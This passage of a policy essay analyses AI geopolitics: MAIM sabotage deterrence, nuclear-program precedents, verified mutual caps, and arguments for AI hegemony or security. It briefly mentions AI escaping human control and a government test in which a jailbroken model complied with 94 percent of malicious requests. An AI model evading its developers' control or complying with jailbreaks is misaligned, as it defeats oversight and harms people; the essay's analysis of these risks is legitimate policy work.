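Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that all this slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, because the premise about Chinese attacks already includes the six-month delay. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. The other 17 percent is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to stop, which is the case with the greatest risk of war.

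By these estimates, a laggard has a fair chance of causing a delay and a much smaller chance of getting the leader to accept limits. The estimates are one researcher's guesses. Raising each by ten points would change the 25 percent to 39, and lowering each by ten would change it to 15. Delaney also counts only delays caused by attacks. If the threat of sabotage alone made American companies more careful, MAIM would be working without any of the attacks in his premise.

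### Red lines, dispersed computing and escalation

Critics of MAIM often begin with the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognize. But companies automate AI research gradually, and if they add a few more chips and hand over a few more tasks each month, a rival never gets a clear moment to act. MIRI adds that fully automated research is about as late as anyone could draw the line, because a program that has crossed it may need very little time to gain a decisive advantage. A foreign government would have to notice the crossing from outside, when even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025),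 Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, and they think early, mild sabotage would show the rival what it must not do. These points are reasonable, but the comparison with the power grid favors their case. Nobody has much need to attack the grid in peacetime, so it's easy to stay well away from that line, whereas AI companies make their money by moving toward the line that would provoke sabotage.

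Inspections would make it easier to see whether a rival has crossed the line, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular because a state would be threatening to punish activity it can't see in order to be allowed to see it. The state could threaten to attack other things until the rival let inspectors in, but that is blackmail on a much larger scale and brings both countries closer to war.

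Sabotage also has to do enough damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that it can. He and two colleagues think that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model and may learn to spread training over many sites. MIRI compares sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

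Defenders of MAIM reply that computing power is still very concentrated, and that hiding or hardening it would take time and money that the leader would otherwise spend on getting ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival that did this would reveal its intentions. This may well be true for now, but if governments came to expect sabotage, they would have strong reason to disperse their computing, so MAIM could become weaker as more people came to believe in it.

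MAIM's supporters therefore want states to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable on purpose. Delaney's list of policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race includes building data centers far from other important infrastructure and not seeking the highest level of cybersecurity. Such vulnerability is hard to combine with a monopoly, because foreign agents who can sabotage a laboratory can probably also steal from it. It is also hard to combine with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, which Hendrycks and his co-authors want too.

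The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data center would be worse. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage isn't credible. If they do make the threat credible, Mazarr fears that each side will watch the other with near paranoia and attack because of a mistake. He points out that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides are always ready to strike first.

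Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence itself creates this danger. Without agreed steps and inspections, frightened states would still attack each other's projects, but with less warning. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which are also preemptive, and say it needs to last only until states have something more stable. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but that doesn't mean governments should turn it into a doctrine. A government that has publicly promised to act may find it harder to wait when the evidence is unclear.

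Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience rather than trying to win the race or slow it. A state that follows this advice gives up much of its veto and tries to take away its rival's. Mazarr thinks this is safe because superintelligence will come gradually and unevenly, one field at a time, so no country will suddenly find itself helpless. If he is wrong, a country that kept its promise may find itself in that position.

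### What happened to nuclear programs

Governments have tried to stop each other's weapons programs since the Second World War. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, mostly during wars. The attacks often delayed programs but rarely did more.

The most famous preventive attack on a nuclear program took place in June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, the centerpiece of Iraq's nuclear program, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, although many people long regarded the attack as proof that a single raid can stop a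 bomb. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. She also finds that it led Saddam Hussein's government to start a secret weapons program where none had existed, and ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Ending that program took much more. In the Gulf War of 1991, American bombers damaged many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others, some of which the United States didn't know about. United Nations inspectors then dismantled the program over several years, in a country that had lost a war and was under sanctions. A state with a veto also needs to know when the veto has worked. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly on the ground that it was rebuilding a nuclear program, and found that it wasn't.

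Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor is stronger evidence that force can stop a program. The reactor was not yet running, Syria bulldozed what was left, and there is no good evidence that Syria tried again. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility to destroy and that neither was on the verge of a bomb. A large program with many sites is much harder to stop by force, and both the United States and China have AI programs of that kind.

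The American plans against China's bomb are a closer parallel to the AGI race, because a nuclear superpower was considering whether to stop a large rival. President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes an official who recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether "kind of an anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple. His administration asked the Soviet Union to help, but Nikita Khrushchev refused. American officials then drew up plans for air attacks and discussed a raid by commandos from Taiwan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that under President Johnson, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike.

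The United States did not attack China's nuclear program. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had concluded by late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not pose a major threat to American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. In his study, quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he predicted that the military problems would be much like the existing ones, such as probing operations and small border wars. An attack without Soviet support would also have been politically damaging, and the president faced an election. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so the United States had misunderstood how the program worked despite having spy planes and satellites.

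Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. The United States could have done enormous damage to the Chinese program but chose not to. A veto therefore requires both a military advantage and a belief, sustained for years, that stopping the rival's program is worth the consequences.

North Korea shows how a cap can fail. In 1994 the United States considered attacking its nuclear facilities, and William Perry, the secretary of defense, later said that he and his colleagues were "prepared to risk a war to stop it". But a war would have been terrible for South Korea, whose capital lies within range of North Korean artillery. The United States and North Korea instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program, let inspectors monitor the freeze, and was to get fuel oil and two power reactors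 in return. The inspectors watched the plutonium at Yongbyon but did not search the whole country for other nuclear work. The freeze lasted about eight years and broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

### When the target can strike back

In all these cases the target had no nuclear weapons when the attacker was deciding whether to strike. States have also considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed countries, but Fuhrmann's record contains very few such attacks. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. During the border crisis of 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites but held back, even though China's small arsenal was probably not a secure deterrent. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor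 in 1991 and missed. China's few bombs were only one of several reasons for Soviet caution, but even a small chance of losing a city is a strong reason not to launch a raid that would only delay a program by a few years.

Any American or Chinese AGI program would be in a country with nuclear weapons, many of them hard to find, which makes some kinds of veto nearly impossible. The victors of the 1991 Gulf War could send inspectors all over Iraq because Iraq had lost and couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. No country could force such inspections on China or the United States without first destroying or disabling the target's nuclear forces. Large open attacks on data centers would be extremely dangerous for the same reason, and a government would probably order them only if it feared something almost as bad as nuclear war.

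A secure deterrent does much less to prevent covert sabotage. No sane government would launch nuclear missiles over a failed training run if nobody could prove why it failed. The saboteur's own deterrent may even protect it, because the victim has to limit its retaliation. So a state can still delay a rival that has a secure deterrent, through small, deniable acts or peaceful pressure such as denying it chips, but it is far less likely to be able to force a cap on the rival's program or end it permanently. Delay may be enough for China, since a few months could erase the American lead, but it would not be enough for an American government that wanted years to make AI safe.

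### A veto by agreement

The remaining way to cap AI programs is by agreement. The United States and China would each limit their own program and let the other verify the limits. Neither would have to be ahead or able to defeat the other. If one cheated, the other could still resume its own program, cut off supplies or, at worst, turn to sabotage, which makes the agreement different from an ordinary promise. Each government would thus have a limited veto over the other's program in exchange for accepting one over its own.

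Such an agreement is stable only if cheating takes longer than catching and stopping the cheat. This means *B* > *D* + *R*, where *B* is the breakout time a state needs to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one, *D* is the time its rival needs to detect the attempt, and *R* is the time the rival needs to respond effectively. If a secret project needs nine months, inspectors notice after four and the other government takes three to decide and act, there are two months to spare. If the project needs only six months, it finishes a month before the rival can stop it. The level of the limit matters so much because it affects the breakout time.

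MIRI wants the limit set much earlier than automated research, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Inspectors can count chips and look at buildings much more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and an earlier limit gives a longer breakout time. But both countries would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. A fixed limit on computing power would also become less restrictive over time. If training costs fall as fast as Amodei guessed, then after two years a permitted data center could train a model that had once required sixteen such data centers. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research into cheaper training, and research is much harder to inspect.

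Hendrycks and Khoja regard early work on methods for checking where chips are and on AI-assisted inspections of data centers as promising. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to develop one. Delaney agrees that a MAIM regime could last for years only with good verification, because otherwise each side would feel pressure to cheat first. Mazarr hopes to get some of the same reassurance from pledges and transparency, without the threat of sabotage.

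Nuclear rivals have accepted limits like this before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. Both had secure deterrents, so neither could have forced the other to sign. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Limits on AGI may be harder to agree on and verify, because computer programs are harder to count than missiles and rivals may expect AGI to transform their economies, which neither superpower expected of these missiles.

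Race advocates have reason to dislike a mutual cap. Wildeford and Delaney note that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. The more a country expects to win, the more it gives up by accepting a cap, so two rivals are most likely to agree while neither is sure whether it will win. After one of them has AGI, the other could object to inspectors for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

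## Hegemony: the power to dictate terms

A country that could stop its rivals' AI programs would still have to bargain with them over territory, trade and the size of armies. A hegemon could dictate the terms on those matters too. Some race advocates openly promise this power, while others use softer language that makes it hard to tell how much power they want.

Hegemony varies in degree. Total hegemony is the power to dictate everything, including who governs. The United States had it over Japan after 1945, when American officials drafted the country's new constitution. Single-issue hegemony is the power to make a rival give way on one matter it regards as vital. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and the United States made them withdraw, mainly by withholding financial help during a run on the pound. Britain had tested an atomic bomb four years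 earlier, but this did not help it resist the financial pressure.

The mildest grade is rule-setting, the power to write rules that others can refuse only by accepting serious losses. Foreign banks, for example, usually obey American sanctions because disobeying could cut off their access to dollars, which they need. If the rules don't affect anything a rival considers vital, rule-setting is closer to leadership than to hegemony.

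### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

The strong claim about AI and world power uses Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and would control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government, so the United States and China could in principle found one together without either being a hegemon.

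In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world and use it to form a singleton. He thought this depended largely on how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence. If it takes days, the first project will probably finish before any other has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time. If it takes months or years, either could happen. He also gave reasons people with such an advantage might not use it, including caution and the fear that a smaller group of insiders would then overthrow them.

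Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner made this possibility the basis of a national strategy. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that those with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, inventing new technologies day and night. They could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

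Aschenbrenner wants America to have this power partly because he fears what a dictator would do with it. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them, whereas robots could obey one person perfectly and forever. He also thinks arms control can't work during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, because a state that cheats for a few months could dominate everyone else. On this view, somebody will become dominant, and a coalition of democracies is the least bad candidate.

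His conclusion requires several steps, each of which could fail separately.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence | A shortage of chips or slow experiments won't hold the research back much |
| Superintelligence does decades of military research in a few years | Weapons designers need few slow physical tests |
| The leader builds the new weapons in large numbers | Robots can quickly expand factories, mines and power supplies |
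| The rival stays far behind | It can't copy, steal or sabotage its way back |
| The leader can defeat everything the rival has, including its nuclear forces | A disarming strike works the first time |
| The rival accepts the leader's terms | It believes the leader's threats and expects to be safe if it gives in |

All of these steps also depend on the leader keeping control of its own AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) treats this as the main point of disagreement between those who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world and those who expect superintelligence to disempower everyone. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become.

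According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance camp also believes that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. The gap in ability may grow for a while, but it shrinks when the leader reaches limits that slow its progress. A leader who wants dominance therefore has to use its lead before the others catch up.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War of 1991, which is his main historical evidence. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages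 were fairly ordinary, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night.

If superintelligence packs a century of military progress into ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years of military technology, so a 20- to 30-year gap requires a lead of two to three years. The present American lead of six to eight months would be worth only five to seven years. For a seven-month lead to produce a 20- to 30-year gap, military technology would have to advance about 35 to 50 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is very fast, but this is a much bolder assumption than a century of progress in a decade.

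The calculation also treats a design as if it were a weapon. The coalition had spent years building weapons and training people to use them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war started. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that even this technology produced such a lopsided result only because Iraqi troops made so many mistakes, such as failing to dig proper positions, and that a more skilled army with the same old equipment would have done better.

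The Gulf War is also weaker evidence for hegemony than for victory in battle. The United Nations Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ignored the deadline. Compellence had failed, so the coalition had to use brute force. Afterward Saddam gave up Kuwait and let in weapons inspectors, but he ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Even with a lead of decades, the United States got its way on a few issues, and only after a war. To decide who governed Iraq, it had to invade in 2003 and fight insurgents for years.

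### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a country can easily get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. If ability grows in many small steps, an AI at level 30 might give a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 but none over a rival at level 29. The leader would then need a large lead, whereas race advocates seem to imagine a level of ability at which an AI gives its owner dominance over anyone with a weaker one. The follower can keep the lead small by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its project, and catching up may be cheaper than pushing the frontier forward. The paper also cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on the history of general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance.

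An intelligence explosion might take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that doesn't control its AI has no advantage. They claim only that a decisive advantage "may be less likely than often portrayed".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small game to show why this matters. In the race advocates' version, two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 if both race, because of the dangers, and from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone, because doing so may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant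 strategy. This is true only if "dominant" means always better, because racing is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices give 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 instead of 0. But if racing alone were worth even slightly less than 3, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too.

### Decisive and overwhelming advantages

Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, because a country that is sure to win a war may still not want to fight it. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its aims against any adversary. A state with an overwhelming advantage can also achieve them with negligible loss to itself. If the United States could certainly overthrow the Chinese government, but a few Chinese missiles might reach American cities first, its advantage would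 be decisive but not overwhelming. Delaney also mentions less dramatic losses, since a confrontation would divert resources from America's rapid growth and end the gains from trade with China.

How much a leader can dictate depends on whether its advantage is overwhelming or merely decisive. Suppose that getting its way on some issue is worth *V* to the leader, and that enforcing its will would certainly work but would bring losses of *C*. A threat to do so is worth carrying out only if *V* > *C*. A state with an overwhelming advantage has total hegemony, because its *C* is close to zero and it can make credible threats about any issue, even one as minor as soybean tariffs. A state with a merely decisive advantage can dictate only on the issues it cares about most, and its rivals will try to keep *C* high.

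Strong states often lose limited wars for this reason. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that the weaker side is usually fighting for its survival and the stronger side isn't. The United States could have destroyed North Vietnam, but it didn't care enough about South Vietnam to accept the sacrifices that would have required. In 2001 American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months. The Taliban still had much worse technology when they retook Kabul twenty years later, but they had cared more about who governed Afghanistan than American voters did.

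Race advocates can answer that resolve matters only because wars require sacrifice. A state that sent robots to fight and then to police the streets might need very little resolve. *Situational Awareness* describes how a dictator could use such robots and near-perfect lie detectors to crush opposition at home, and a conqueror could presumably do the same abroad. This answer works if the victim is as far behind as the Taliban were. A rival whose AGI was only a few months behind the leader's could build robots too, and make conquest require sacrifice again.

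John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who thinks great powers seek as much power as they can get, argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state has ever achieved hegemony over the whole world. He thinks none is likely to, largely because it is so hard to send armies across oceans against another great power. The exception would be a state with clear nuclear superiority, meaning it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Otherwise a state can at best dominate its own region, as the United States does.

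Aschenbrenner accepts something close to Mearsheimer's condition and thinks superintelligence would satisfy it, because he expects whoever controls it to be able to destroy even a rival's nuclear forces. If he is wrong about that, total hegemony over China or Russia is very unlikely, but the milder forms may still be possible. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion". Suez is an example of such coercion, although Britain was an unusually easy target because it depended on American money and goodwill.

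### The deal Aschenbrenner would offer China

Aschenbrenner's plan for using this dominance is surprisingly mild. The United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a ban on spreading the technology. America would be demanding a veto over dangerous AI, although it would have the power to demand much more.

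China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce. Delaney suggests the United States could make it more believable by building into its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and having the AI block any attempt to create a new AI without that rule. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint, and Beijing would also need a way to check that the rule was there.

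Timing is also a problem, because the deal comes after America's victory is clear and China may turn to sabotage before then, as proponents of MAIM predict. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make racing attractive also imply a higher risk of great-power war. Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least initially, and wants a long lead so that rivals see no point in a last attempt at sabotage.

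He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. In his account, the United States led, offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology, and got a nonproliferation regime backed by American power. American power helped, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 began as a joint proposal by the United States and the Soviet Union, when neither could dictate to the other. The earlier Baruch Plan failed, even though the United States was the only nuclear power when it proposed the plan.

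### The entente

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a softer kind of dominance, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would get a clear lead in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

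This bargain goes beyond rule-setting, because a government that gives up competing militarily with a superior coalition has conceded a vital interest, and one that is also expected to become more democratic may be giving up its own existence. But Amodei wants adversaries to choose the bargain and doesn't propose conquest. The entente therefore falls somewhere between single-issue and total hegemony, depending on how hard the coalition pushes for democracy.

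Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", a world where democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The years after 1991 suggest that this kind of advantage has limits. In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal trading status depend on human rights progress. China made little, and a year later he dropped the condition. Even with no serious rival, the United States did not get its way on a matter that the Chinese Communist Party regarded as vital.

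Offering to share AI with countries that join the coalition is also risky, because generous sharing may give away part of the coalition's lead. Amodei compares the offer with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. But if the coalition shares too little, countries will have less reason to join.

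Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, rejects the plan. Tegmark (2024) reports in *The Hopium Wars* that some supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He calls it a suicide race because both sides lose if either one builds AGI that nobody knows how to control, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone solves this problem. He also thinks an American race would make China virtually certain to race too, with both sides cutting corners on safety.

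Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also believe AI could escape human control. They disagree with him about whether their side would let it happen. His conclusion therefore depends on his pessimism about control, which he bases on the state of the research and the lack of any published plan. If companies learn to control AGI in time, his "suicide race" becomes an ordinary arms race that one side can win.

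Tegmark would have countries develop "tool AI", AI that people can control, as fast as they can, and forbid AGI until its developers can prove it safe. The United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then jointly strong-arm the rest of the world into following. So his alternative also involves some hegemony, which the two countries would share over everyone else.

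In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Someone might answer that AI will become powerful enough to make all these things unimportant. He then asks why the United States should expect to control such an AI. Hegemony may thus need an AI that is strong enough to outweigh everything else a great power has and still obeys its owner. Such an AI isn't impossible, but advocates have to argue for both properties.

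### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

By May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, was using more cautious language. It expects a continuing contest, not a race with a finish line, on four fronts: the models' ability, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and each country's political stability during the economic transition. It considers the models' ability the most important but thinks a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead by using them better.

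In the scenario Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028, and the lead is growing. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies compete only in a narrow group of autocracies. Democracies set the norms for AI. The American advantage deters aggression and gives the United States "significant leverage" to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

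In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers have got further into infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers in much of the world, which gives the Communist Party influence there. The balance of power shifts toward China even though American models are still slightly better.

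Anthropic's goals are mostly about setting rules and partly about security. To show why it matters who writes the rules, it cites an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. A country that led the market could press others to adopt stricter standards without threatening anyone's territory or government.

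But the company also says democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. It doesn't say what the terms are. If they cover safety tests and tariffs, getting them requires little more than rule-setting. But "strategic competition" could also include Taiwan or the size of China's nuclear arsenal, and a state that could dictate terms on those would have at least single-issue hegemony. The aim would be clearer if the company named something that Beijing refuses today but would have to accept if America were two years ahead.

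The 12-to-24-month lead also falls within the range that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. He thinks such a lead would give the United States complete dominance, while Anthropic describes leverage in a continuing contest. They disagree about how much military power a year of AI progress would bring. If Aschenbrenner is right, a country following Anthropic's plan would gain the capacity for total hegemony whether or not it wanted it. Anthropic's own argument partly supports this, since the company expects the lead to reinforce itself as talent and allies gather around the leader.

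### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

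He still wants to stay ahead of China. According to The Indian Express, he says that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft and distillation. But the lead is mainly meant to buy time and prevent Chinese dominance, so the plan is closer to security than the entente was. It calls for China to coordinate on AI in some form, a much smaller demand than ending military competition.

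The plan is easier to carry out with a longer lead. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risks. The present lead is too short for that, so democracies need either China's cooperation or the lead that Anthropic hopes to have in 2028. Cooperation requires Beijing's trust, which is harder to get because of the chip controls meant to secure that lead. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, sees Amodei's language as another obstacle. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger" and "militarily existential".

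The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described the essay's plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This is partly propaganda, but Beijing also has a reason to judge an American lead by what it would make possible, because the American government, not Amodei, would decide how to use it. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposes the slowdown and insists on keeping the advantage over China.

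## Security: not being coerced by a rival that has AGI

A government can want a lead in AI without wanting to dictate terms to anyone. It may only fear what a rival with AGI would do if the government had none of its own. This is probably the most persuasive reason for racing, since people can accept it without believing their country should run the world.

### The defensive case for racing

Even if American leaders have no hostile aims toward China, they can't know what China would do with AGI. If they trusted its present leaders, they would still have to trust the next ones. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors and its rivals to the Aztecs.

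Some opponents of a race describe the danger just as vividly. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a country that alone has AGI and puts tens of millions of artificial Oppenheimers to work in each data center. They could perfect hypersonic missiles, design bioweapons that target particular genes, and pilot millions of combat drones with the skill of the best human aces. The country would also have a motive to attack before its rivals got AGI.

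Even a small chance of becoming unable to resist a rival that has AGI could justify a great deal of effort, because a country may never recover from that position, whereas it can correct overspending on AI by cutting the next year's budget. This reasoning holds even if China is not unusually aggressive. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, and add that the United States is ahead.

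This is a good argument for not falling far behind a rival that a country has reason to fear, but not yet for being first. How far behind is too far depends on what the country wants to protect.

### Survival, blackmail, allies and freedom to act

People who call AI a matter of national security may have any of four things in mind.

| What the country wants to keep | What a rival with AGI must be unable to do | What this requires |
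|---|---|---|
| Its survival as a state | Conquer it or overthrow its government | A secure deterrent, or some other way to make conquest unbearable |
| Freedom from blackmail | Get its way by threatening lesser harm | Computer systems and services that recover quickly, and a believable way to hit back |
| Its allies | Conquer or blackmail countries it has promised to defend | Forces that can defend them, or a believable promise to risk its own cities for them |
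| Freedom to act abroad | Keep its ships, troops and companies out of distant regions | Conventional forces about as good as the rival's in those regions |

Survival depends least on keeping up in AI, as long as the rival's AGI can't find or disable the country's nuclear weapons. The other security goals depend more on keeping up, because AGI would probably improve hacking and conventional weapons long before it could defeat a nuclear arsenal.

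The United States and China could both be safe from conquest and blackmail, but at most one of them could have complete freedom to act in a given place. China, for example, would like to be secure against the American navy operating freely off its coast. Freedom to act abroad therefore goes beyond security in the strict sense, and a government that insists on it everywhere wants something closer to hegemony.

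### Goldstein and Salib's two possibilities

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think AGI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more than who gets AGI first. They consider two possibilities.

If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world, because a nuclear-armed country without AGI could still answer an invasion by destroying the invader's cities, however good the invader's drones were. But a nuclear threat is believable only if the stakes are high enough. The United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear attack over Ukraine, because Americans would not have risked a Russian counterstrike to stop an invasion that didn't endanger their country's existence. In wars like this one, the side with the stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win, and AGI could make one side's forces much stronger.

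Goldstein and Salib think an AGI superpower might therefore start many more proxy wars. The risk of all-out nuclear war might not rise much, as long as the superpower didn't invade countries with working nuclear arsenals. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would lose the power to police the world. For example, it probably couldn't threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

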